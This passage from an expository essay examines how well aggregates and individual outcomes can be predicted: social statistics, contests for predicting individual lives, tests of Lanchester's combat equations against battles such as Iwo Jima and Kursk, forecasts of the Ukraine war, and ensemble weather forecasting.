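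The method also depends on the type of avalanche. In the sandpile, an avalanche dies out if it reaches an area with too few grains, so clearing a few sites is enough to stop it. Cajueiro and Andrade warn that a snow slide that grows as it moves may not respond the same way. For earthquakes, energy is a further obstacle. It would take about 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 7, and each might trigger a larger one.

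## Social data: predictable rates and unpredictable lives

Most of the events that governments count, such as births, deaths and crimes, add only one each to a total, so no single event can dominate a year's figures the way a few enormous wars dominate the count of battle deaths. The 1/√N rule therefore has a good chance of working. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet noticed in the 1820s and 1830s how regular such counts were. French prosecutors accused 6,988 people of serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829, and the courts convicted 61 or 62 percent of them every year.

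The sociologist Émile Durkheim found the same regularity in suicide, an act that seems entirely private. In *Suicide* (1897) he reported that France had 135 suicides per million people a year in 1866–70 and 150 in 1871–75. Over the same periods, the rate went from 277 to 258 in Denmark and from 30 to 35 in Italy. Durkheim thought these persistent differences between countries showed that social forces act on individuals from outside.

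Averaging explains part of this stability. If about 7,200 people are accused in a year, each independently of the others, chance alone typically moves the total by about 85. But averaging cannot explain why the Danish rate stayed far above the Italian one, which requires the underlying conditions to change slowly. The rise of 467 in the French figures between 1827 and 1828 is too large for chance, so these conditions do change a little.

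A modern life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, shows both the regularity and how it can break. The US National Center for Health Statistics reported these deaths per 100,000 people:

| Age | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 129 | 129 | 160 |
| 45–54 | 396 | 392 | 474 |
| 65–74 | 1,783 | 1,765 | 2,072 |
| 85 and over | 13,451 | 13,229 | 15,211 |

A forecast for 2019 based on the 2018 rates would have been within 2 percent for each of these groups. In 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, the rates were 15 to 24 percent higher than in 2019, and total deaths rose from 2.85 million to 3.38 million. If deaths were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 1,700. The actual rise was about 300 times that. The deaths were far from independent because a new virus raises everyone's risk at once.

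Even in a normal year, the rates help little with predicting when a given person will die. Breen and Seltzer, in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, linked the 1940 US census to the death records of 121,000 men born in 1910 who died between the ages of 65 and 95. Among men who reached 65, those with a college education lived nearly three years longer than those with only elementary schooling. But a combination of seven machine-learning methods, using the men's social and economic circumstances around age 30, explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in age at death. Its typical error was less than one percent smaller than the error from predicting the average age at death for everyone. The gap between the groups is small compared with the spread of ages at death within each group, which is more than 25 years.

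More information about health and habits improves predictions of individual lifespan, but they remain imprecise. *The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) used more than 150 predictors from a survey of older Americans. Its twelve models ranked people by risk fairly well but left most of the variation in lifespan unexplained. Machine learning did about as well as older statistical methods.

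### The Fragile Families Challenge

Lifespan depends on decades of later events, so outcomes over a few years of childhood might be easier to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a prediction contest. The contest used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000 and interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected from birth to age 9.

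The contestants had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries used machine learning.

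The score, R², is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is about 11 percent smaller than from predicting the average when R² is 0.2, and less than 3 percent smaller when it is 0.05.

A simple regression with four predictors did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The entries' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, even though the teams had used very different methods, and combining them barely improved accuracy. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large mainly for the families in which the event happened.

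The contest covered only six outcomes in one study and excluded genetic and geographic data for privacy reasons. But the failure is hard to blame on any one team or method.

### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning algorithm had predicted. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

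E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term is the variation among children who look identical in the data. The second measures how far the prediction is from the true average for those children. The survey coarse-grains each child's life, and closure fails when it gives the same record to children whose futures differ, which makes the first term large.

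The interviews turned up several ways for this to happen. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey at age 9 her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended online school unsupervised in the basement during the term when his grades were recorded, and he played video games there. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. In other cases, the relevant circumstances existed before age 9 but the survey recorded them badly. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but when Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, the lowest available answer was "not very close". Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

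Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Asking more questions lowers the first term but can raise the second, because there are more relationships to learn from the same number of children. A model with 1,000 variables and effects involving at most two at a time has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the contest provided data on 2,121 children.

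They call the first term "irreducible error", meaning that no algorithm can remove it without different data. The term is unrelated to Wolfram's irreducibility. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, a 2024 reply, objects to treating the split as fixed, because new kinds of data keep making supposedly irreducible error reducible. Lundberg and colleagues define the term relative to a chosen set of variables and say that the error falls when the variables change, so the dispute is partly about terminology. But some of this error would remain whatever a survey measured, because a survey taken when a child is 9 cannot record a father's later death.

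### Registers and life sequences

Denmark and the Netherlands keep records on their whole populations, which cover far more people than a survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) turned Danish records of jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits into sequences resembling sentences. They used these to train life2vec, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. From data for 2008 to 2015, life2vec predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11 percent better than the best of the simpler methods.

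News reports often described life2vec as 79 percent accurate at predicting death. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), which built the model, explained in an online FAQ that the 78.8 percent figure comes from a test set in which half the people died. In the real population of that age, more than 95 percent survive, so always predicting survival would be over 95 percent accurate.

Suppose the model is right 78.8 percent of the time both for people who die and for people who survive, and 5 percent of people die. Of 10,000 people, it would flag 394 of the 500 who die and 2,014 of the 9,500 who survive. About 16 percent of those flagged would die, roughly three times the average risk. That would be valuable to an insurer with many policies, but most of the warnings would be wrong. The preprint *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) looks at five people who died although the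 model had placed them at low risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest like the Fragile Families Challenge, run under better conditions. Entrants predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used registers covering about six million people, and others used a detailed survey of 1,382. The F1 score combines the share of actual parents a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

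| Method | F1 with registers | F1 with survey |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, partner, education and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| One question about plans for children | | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The best register model found 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of those it picked had one. The register and survey scores are not directly comparable, because more of the survey respondents had children. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model, trained on four million cases, still did no better than the survey model, which used people's answers about their plans. Beyond about 100,000 cases, extra data hardly improved the register model.

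The ceiling comes from a simulation of chance in reproduction. Two couples with the same plans and health can conceive in different months, a pregnancy can end in miscarriage, and contraception can fail. The best models fall well short of the ceiling, so biological chance accounts for only part of the error. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the decision trees that won.

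*LifeSentence* reproduced population patterns well but often failed to predict individual lives. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey and had it continue the histories of others. The ages at which its simulated people had children, married and died closely matched the real distributions, although this was a fairly easy test because the model had learned from people in the same survey. The model correctly predicted both a person's next major event and the age at which it would happen 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent for the next best method.

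### When people copy each other

All these averages rely on people's outcomes being mostly independent. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested what happens when they are not, in the Music Lab experiment. More than 14,000 people, mostly teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

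Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who had chosen independently. The best songs rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. One song that ranked 26th for quality came first in one world and 40th in another. A second version of the experiment strengthened the social influence by listing the songs in order of popularity, and the results of the worlds diverged further.

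We can use a simple model to see when copying keeps individual choices from averaging out. Each listener in turn downloads one of two equally good songs. With probability c the listener copies a randomly chosen earlier listener, and otherwise picks a song by tossing a coin.

- **c = 0.** Each song's share after 10,000 listeners is 50 percent, give or take half a point.
- **c below ½.** The spread still shrinks as 1/√N, but its variance is 1/(1 − 2c) times as large. At c = 0.25, 10,000 listeners give the same precision as 5,000 independent ones.
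- **c above ½.** The spread shrinks only as N^(−(1−c)). At c = 0.9, it takes about a thousand times as many listeners to halve it.
- **c = 1.** If each song starts with one download, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. More listeners make it settle down, but nobody can know in advance where.

The last case, with a correlation of one third between any two listeners, is like that of the insurer whose houses all stand on the same river. Moderate copying makes a poll or sales forecast less precise, while strong copying makes the result depend on what the first few people happened to do. Music Lab had only about 700 listeners per world, so it does not show whether the differences between worlds would have shrunk with millions of listeners.

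In all eight worlds, however, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. A record company could therefore have forecast that a few songs would take a large share of the market, but not which ones.

### Acting on an aggregate

Changing an aggregate raises a further problem, because people may respond to the change. The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969, while inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. Some economists took this to mean that a government could accept more inflation to get less unemployment. By 1975 both were higher, with inflation at 9.1 percent and unemployment at 8.5 percent.

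Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had given the reason in the late 1960s. In a simplified form,

u = u* − b(π − πᵉ),

where u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Let u* be 5 percent and b be ½. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 6, firms and workers mistake some of the rise in prices for a rise in demand, and unemployment falls to 3 percent. Once they expect 6 percent, unemployment returns to 5 and the inflation remains. As long as expectations hold still, the data trace out a tidy curve, and a government that relies on that curve makes expectations move.

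The American economist Robert Lucas generalized the point in 1976. He argued that relations between economic totals depend on people's decisions, which in turn depend on the policy in force, so a model fitted under one policy may fail under another. This *Lucas critique* is a social example of an aggregate that forecasts well until someone intervenes. Lucas proposed modeling tastes and technology, which policy changes are less likely to alter but which are much harder to measure than inflation.

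Publishing a forecast can change people's behavior, as a policy can. Suppose 1,000 drivers normally use a road, and one stays away for every two cars the traffic service forecasts. A forecast of 1,000 cars then results in 500, but a forecast of 667 turns out right because 333 drivers stay away. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Finding it requires knowing how they will react. The smoothness condition fails when an opponent is trying to prove the forecast wrong. If a general publishes which of two bridges he will attack and the enemy always defends that bridge, any forecast that he will find it undefended will be wrong. Forecasts of death rates at age 85 don't have this problem, since people cannot do much in response to a life table.

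Errors in measuring an aggregate can also be shared, as the pandemic's effects were. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research examined 2,858 polls from the 2020 US elections. The national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 percentage points, the largest error in 40 years. A single poll of 1,000 people has a random error of about 3 points in the lead, so random error alone should leave an average of 50 such polls off by less than half a point. The task force could not establish the cause of the larger error, but it suspected that the people who answered polls differed politically from similar people who did not. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points, so the polls still had the right winner, but the same error in a closer race could have put the wrong candidate ahead.

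### Forecasting the results of experiments

A randomized trial measures what happens when someone intervenes, so a forecast of its result is more useful for choosing a policy than a forecast based on past correlations. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether language models can forecast trial results. Economists often register a trial's plan before they have results. Vivalt gave these plans to several models without web access and asked for each treatment's average effect. She scored each model only on results that first became public after its training data ended.

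The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Effects are in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points on a test with an SD of 15 points.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |

Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040. Some of Astra's error comes from chance in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract this, Astra's squared error was less than half that of the average of other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out harder to predict. Vivalt notes that AI has overtaken people on some other forecasting tasks, including geopolitical events.

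The evidence is still limited. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the plans, only 1,459 could be matched with a published result and passed quality checks, and most of the papers covered few distinct settings compared with the range of policies a government might consider. The training data may also have included some of the results, although Vivalt excluded papers with any known earlier disclosure. A trial of a job-training scheme with 1,000 places measures its effect on the participants, but a national scheme would also change how much employers value the certificate.

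Another approach is to simulate the participants with a language model. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned one on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, and *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports that its answers in new studies were 26 percent closer to the human distribution than those of the original model. A closer match does not guarantee a correct estimate of the treatment effect. If 50 percent of the untreated group and 53 percent of the treated group agree with a statement, a simulation that gives 52 and 51 percent is within two points for both groups but reverses the effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) raises this objection.

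Language models do less well on individuals. In the Dutch contest, the fine-tuned language model was no better than decision trees, and LifeSentence was wrong about most people's next event. Even a perfect forecast of an average effect is little help in predicting one person's outcome. If a treatment raises an outcome by exactly 0.1 SD and the outcome follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 53 percent of the time.

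## Lanchester's equations tested against battle records

Battle casualties add up over thousands of separate exchanges of fire, so they might average out as deaths in a life table do. But soldiers act under common orders, and the enemy tries to make forecasts fail. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester nevertheless proposed a closed law for combat, in which the present number of soldiers on each side determines the later numbers. The Russian officer M. Osipov independently reached similar equations in 1915.

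### The square, linear and logarithmic laws

Let R and G be the numbers of soldiers in a red and a green army. Suppose that everyone can aim at any enemy soldier. Each green soldier puts g red soldiers out of action per day, and each red soldier puts r green ones out of action. Then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

If we multiply the first equation by 2rR and the second by 2gG, both right-hand sides become −2rgRG. So rR² and gG² fall at the same rate, and their difference never changes:

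rR² − gG² = constant.

This is Lanchester's *square law*. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) explains that the sign of the constant determines which army survives. Suppose 1,000 red soldiers fight 700 green soldiers of equal quality. In units where r = g = 1, the constant is 1,000² − 700² = 510,000, so when the last green soldier falls, √510,000 ≈ 714 red soldiers are left and 286 have been lost.

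Lanchester used the law to argue for concentrating forces. If the red army fights the 700 as two groups of 350, one after the other, it ends with 869 soldiers instead of 714. To match 1,000 opponents, the 700 would need to be about twice as effective per soldier, since (1,000/700)² ≈ 2.04.

The *linear law* applies when soldiers fire into an area without aiming at individuals. Their hits depend on both the number of shooters and the number of targets in the area, so dR/dt = −gGR and dG/dt = −rRG. The quantity rR − gG stays constant, and 300 of the 1,000 survive. The same quantity stays constant in a battle of one-on-one duels, which was how Lanchester pictured ancient warfare. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that numbers count for less here. The 700 need only be 1.43 times as effective to fight on equal terms.

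The *logarithmic law*, which others proposed after Lanchester, makes each side's losses proportional to its own size, regardless of the enemy's size. It could describe losses from disease, or from fire so destructive that its effect depends only on how many people are exposed to it.

| Law | Losses are proportional to | Kind of fighting | Losses among the 1,000 when the 700 have lost half |
|---|---|---|---|
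| Square | the enemy's numbers | aimed fire | 205 |
| Linear | both sides' numbers, multiplied | duels, or unaimed fire into an area | 350 |
| Logarithmic | the side's own numbers | disease, very destructive fire | 500 |

All three treat an army as a number and leave out everything else, including where the soldiers are, what they can see and whether they want to fight. Analysts have developed the theory much further than they have tested it. The Dupuy Institute, which collects data on battles, makes this complaint in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018). In *Putting the art before the force* (2010), Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce counted more than 700 theoretical developments in over ninety years but found no successful validation for a complex land battle.

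### Iwo Jima

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, carried out one of the first tests, on the American capture of Iwo Jima in February and March 1945. The battle suits the equations unusually well because the defenders received no reinforcements, could not withdraw, and nearly all fought to the death. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at the start and another 19,000 within a week, against 21,500 Japanese.

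Engel had daily American casualties, but for the Japanese he had only the numbers at the start and the end. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, which gave 0.0106 Japanese casualties per American soldier per day. A similar calculation gave 0.0544 American casualties per Japanese soldier per day. Each defender, firing from caves and bunkers, caused about five times as many casualties per day as each attacker. With these two rates, the square law closely matched the recorded American strength. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's “A Verification of Lanchester's Law”*, found that the law fitted revised data about as well.

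Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated Engel's analysis and measured the fit with R². Engel's square-law curve scored 0.9937, compared with 0.90 for the best linear law and 0.94 for the best logarithmic law. Stymfal also tried over 10,000 variants that lie between and beyond the three laws, and a wide range of them scored above 0.99. He attributes this to the missing Japanese records, which leave each model's daily Japanese strengths unconstrained except on the first and last days.

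The score is also high because the model was fitted to American strength, a running total whose biggest jumps are the landings, which the model takes as given. Daily losses are a harder test. Using the daily figures that Stymfal lists, Engel's fit explains about 68 percent of the variation in American losses. It gives 1,138 losses on the second day, when the Americans lost 1,894, and 725 on the fourteenth, when they lost 204. A straight line falling from the first day to the last explains 69 percent. The Iwo Jima data therefore show that losses declined as the defenders died, but they hardly distinguish Lanchester's explanation from a straight-line decline.

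### The Ardennes and Kursk

A stronger test needs daily records from both sides, which are very rare. Researchers have compiled them for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, known as the Battle of the Bulge, and for the German attack on the Soviet lines at Kursk in July 1943. Most tests use a general equation,

dx/dt = −a yᵖ x^q,

where x is the strength of the side taking losses and y is the strength of its enemy. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law has both equal to 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1.

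Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, armored carriers and artillery into one weighted measure of strength. He fitted four versions of the equation to ten days of the campaign, and the linear law fitted best in all four. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign and added air attacks. He found that each side's losses depended on its own strength and not on the enemy's, and that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

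Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explained why researchers working on the same battle kept disagreeing. Very different exponents fit the data about equally well, so small changes in method can greatly change which exponents fit best. None of the three laws fit either battle well, and none fit consistently better than the others. According to Pincombe and colleagues, R² was about 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk.

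Work by Lucas and J. A. Dinges, which Pincombe and colleagues also describe, improved the Kursk results in two ways. Counting only the units that were fighting each day raised R² to 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. These fits are the best evidence for Lanchester from Kursk. Splitting the battle into four phases, from the German attack on prepared defences to the final withdrawal, raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws. But predicting the average loss in each phase also gave an R² of 0.8, so troop numbers added almost nothing once the phase was known.

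Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that no single square law fitted the data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Treating the campaign as three separate battles gave a better fit, but so did dividing it into three periods with constant daily losses. They considered the law neither proved nor disproved.

Pincombe and colleagues looked for the reason in the Kursk records. On days when the Soviets had more troops relative to the Germans, they also lost more relative to the Germans, with a correlation of 0.70. The square law predicts the opposite. One suggested explanation is that commanders match their forces to the threat they expect, so a side's own strength reflects the enemy's. Pincombe and colleagues doubt this, because such matching could mimic the logarithmic law only if one or both of Lanchester's own laws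 actually governed the losses.

They then multiplied the tonnage of small-arms ammunition that the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet troops. This product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, as the linear law would predict if small-arms fire caused the losses. However, from the fourth day on, the amount of ammunition was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots. This is a closure failure, because losses depended on how intensely the troops fought, which a headcount leaves out. The evidence comes only from the two-week battle at Kursk, so the exact correlations might not hold for other battles.

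### Fitting a battle and forecasting one

Almost all these tests use coefficients chosen after the losses were known. A planner has to supply them before the battle, and the predicted losses are sensitive to them. If all 73,000 Americans had landed on Iwo Jima on the first day, the square law with Engel's coefficients would give about 18,600 American casualties. Halving each American's effectiveness raises that to about 48,800. Nobody had a reliable way to measure that effectiveness in advance.

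Early casualty figures are of limited help in predicting the rest of a battle. After ten days on Iwo Jima, the Americans had lost 10,666 soldiers. A straight line fitted to the daily losses over those ten days reaches zero on day 23 and implies a total of about 15,600. The fighting lasted 36 days, and the total was 20,865. A straight line describes the whole battle as well as the square law does only if it is fitted afterwards.

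Some models also need information that is available only in hindsight. Bracken included a factor for which side was attacking, and he noted that analysts do not generally know this before a war. The division of Kursk into four phases also comes from historical accounts of the fighting. Searching thousands of combinations of exponents and coefficients will probably turn up one that fits any smooth decline, but a forecast made beforehand cannot benefit from that search.

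New models are still tested on old battles. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) uses Iwo Jima and Kursk for verification. Testing on records that researchers have studied for decades can expose a bad model, but it gives little evidence of how a good one would perform in the next war.

### Force ratios and the winner

A commander may care more about who wins than about the casualty curve. According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to win. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) checked this rule against 543 battles between 1620 and 1973.

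| Attackers per defender | Battles | Share the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 106 | 68% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 189 | 62% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 104 | 49% |
| 1 or fewer | 144 | 51% |

Outnumbering the enemy helps, but not by much. Attackers with a threefold numerical advantage still failed about a third of the time, and attackers with no advantage won half their battles. Always predicting that the attacker would win would have been correct in 58 percent of these battles, while always picking the larger army would have been correct in at most 57 percent. The force ratio is more useful for adjusting an estimate of the odds than for predicting the winner.

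The relationship is weak partly because outnumbered commanders usually attack only when they have some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, attackers without a numerical advantage won 11 of 15 battles, while attackers with a threefold advantage won one of five. Yigit attributes this to Israeli air superiority and discipline. In the two world wars, where such differences were probably smaller, the ratio mattered more. Attackers with at least a threefold advantage won 69 percent of their battles, and those with no numerical advantage won 32 percent.

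Models that also consider leadership, air sorties, tanks and intelligence make better predictions, and have classified up to 79 percent of test battles correctly. But Yigit warns that factors such as the combatants' abilities can be subjective and may be unknown before a conflict, so this figure probably overstates how well a forecaster could do.

Predicting the winner also requires a rule for when an army gives up, which Lanchester's equations do not contain. Few armies fight to the last soldier as the Japanese did on Iwo Jima. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a study of the American Civil War, modelled the chance of winning using the share of its soldiers that each side could lose and still fight. A smaller army that fights until it has lost 30 percent of its soldiers can beat a larger one that retreats after losing 10 percent.

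### Biddle's argument about force employment

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the study of war had a weak empirical foundation. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted existing explanations of victory into those based on numbers, on technology, and on *force employment*, meaning how armies use their troops and weapons.

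Biddle argues that modern firepower kills exposed troops, so armies survive by using cover, dispersing, suppressing the enemy's fire and moving in small units. Defenders also need depth and reserves. He called these methods the modern system. In March 1918, German troops using early versions of them broke through the British lines, although the two sides had roughly equal numbers on the Western Front as a whole. In July 1944, British forces in Normandy attacked with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but a deep German defence stopped them after a few miles.

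According to a review of Biddle's *Military Power* (2005), force employment, or how forces are used, plays "as big a role as" the size and technology of the two sides. This claim is easier to defend than the common summary of Biddle, that the use of forces matters more than their numbers. His results for territory gained were mixed, and he accepts that numbers matter when both sides fight skilfully.

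Yigit defends the use of force ratios by arguing that the famous counterexamples are exceptions with causes of their own. In 1973 an Israeli force crossed the Suez Canal against an Egyptian force with slightly more tanks, but Israel controlled the air. In 1879 British troops at Ulundi defeated nearly four times as many Zulus because they had far better weapons. This defense is not very convincing, because nearly every battle has some such special feature, and excluding the battles that numbers did not decide makes force ratios look like better predictors than they are.

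Larger samples provide a better defence of the equations. In more than 900 engagements that French armies fought between 1792 and 1815, larger numbers were associated with victory, but also with higher casualties. Lanchester's equations can also accommodate Biddle's point, because the coefficients r and g can stand for skill as well as weapons. But the equations then depend on quantities that nobody can count before the fighting starts, whereas troops and tanks are fairly easy to count.

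The 1991 Gulf War shows how large the resulting errors can be. Some forecasts put American casualties in the thousands or tens of thousands, but about 150 Americans died in battle. The forecasters had good estimates of the size of Iraq's army, which was large and had modern equipment, but they greatly overestimated how effectively it would fight.

### Forecasts of the war in Ukraine

The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested forecasts made before the outcome was known. Early that month, American officials told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, with about 4,000 Russian and 15,000 Ukrainian military deaths. Russian planners expected the main operation to take about ten days. Kyiv held, and the Russian army withdrew from the surrounding region around the beginning of April. By the summer of 2025, Western estimates of Russian deaths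 had reached about 200,000.

Knowing the ratio of forces near Kyiv would not have corrected the forecast, because the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, later put the Russian advantage north of the city at about twelve to one. But Yigit's figures suggest that a forecaster who knew only the ratio should not have been certain, because a third of attackers with large advantages fail. The forecasts of deaths failed for a related reason. They assumed a short war, and the total number of deaths depends on how long the losses continue as well as on their rate.

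Once the front had settled, forecasters had a record of losses to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Russian Equipment Losses Using Time Series and Deep Learning Models*, Teagan (2025) applied five statistical and machine-learning methods to daily and monthly counts from WarSpotting, a project that documents destroyed equipment from public images, and projected Russian losses to the end of 2025. Two kinds of neural network gave stable and consistent forecasts, especially with daily data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the forecasts are accurate, since a model that always predicts last year's average is also stable. The forecasts also cover only losses that people photograph.

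Slow advances were similarly regular over long periods. Russian forces took roughly 4,000 square kilometres in 2024 and about 5,000 in 2025, each less than one percent of Ukraine. A forecast that the 2024 pace would continue would have been about 20 percent too low for 2025. It would still have been useful for planning supplies, but not for predicting which towns would fall.

Such extrapolations can fail when the rules governing losses change, as they did with the spread of drones. Artillery caused most casualties early in the war, but by 2025 drones caused perhaps 70 percent of them on both sides. Armored vehicles became so vulnerable near the front that Russian units increasingly attacked on foot or on motorcycles. A model with coefficients from 2022 would describe a way of fighting that had largely disappeared.

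*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that researchers have also applied Lanchester's equations to Ukraine. A simpler forecast has better support in a long war. Kursk and Inchon–Seoul suggest that losses stay near a constant average while the kind of fighting stays the same, so recent loss rates are a reasonable guide to the next few months. Forecasts of who will win a battle are much weaker, and the large databases justify odds of around two to one at best from numbers alone.

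Forecasts of when a front will break have the least support. Lanchester's equations do not include geography, so they cannot represent a breakthrough at one place, and an attacker has good reason to hide the date. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine talked openly about an offensive in the south, and Russia moved troops there. In September, Ukrainian forces attacked the thinly held Russian lines in the northeast and retook most of the Kharkiv region in about two weeks. In 2023, Russia expected an attack in the south and spent months laying minefields, and the Ukrainian advance there stopped after little more than ten kilometres.

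## One outcome from a forecast of many

War forecasters can rarely check their odds, because there are few campaigns and no two are much alike. Weather forecasters can, because they issue probabilities every day and learn the outcome within about two weeks. Most of these probabilities come from an *ensemble forecast*, a set of model runs from slightly different starting states that forecasters treat as a probability distribution. An ensemble typically has 20 to 50 runs, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. If 35 of 50 runs have rain in Paris on Saturday, the forecast chance of rain is 70 percent.

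The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run ensembles operationally since 1992. Its physical model now makes 51 runs up to 15 days ahead, with cells about 9 kilometres wide. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly in the atmosphere, so the choice of starting states matters. As Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, describe it, run number i starts from

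xᵢ = x₀ + (eᵢ − ē) + sᵢ.

Here x₀ is the best estimate of the present atmosphere. ECMWF also makes several alternative estimates, and eᵢ − ē is the difference between one of them and their mean. The last term, sᵢ, is a random mixture of the disturbances that grow fastest. ECMWF tunes the size of sᵢ until the spread of the runs matches the typical error of the forecast. The spread therefore comes partly from physics and partly from a record of past forecasts, which is not available for a new kind of problem.

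Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run AIFS ENS, an ensemble that uses a neural network trained on weather records from 1979 to 2023. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that each run adds its own random noise inside the network. AIFS ENS makes a forecast about ten times faster than the physical model and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy.

### Checking the probabilities

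A forecaster's probabilities are *reliable*, or calibrated, if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. To check this, we collect all the days with a 70 percent chance of rain and count how many were wet, then do the same for the other probabilities. On a graph of observed frequency against forecast probability, a reliable system's points lie on the diagonal. If only half of the 70 percent days were wet, the forecasts were overconfident. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025) found such overconfidence in one version of GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, but good reliability once the model received realistic ocean conditions.

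A second test ranks the observation among the runs. With 50 runs, the observed temperature can fall below all of them, above all of them or in one of the 49 gaps between them. In a reliable ensemble, all 51 places are equally likely, so the observation should fall outside the range of the runs about 4 percent of the time. If it falls outside more often, the runs are too similar.

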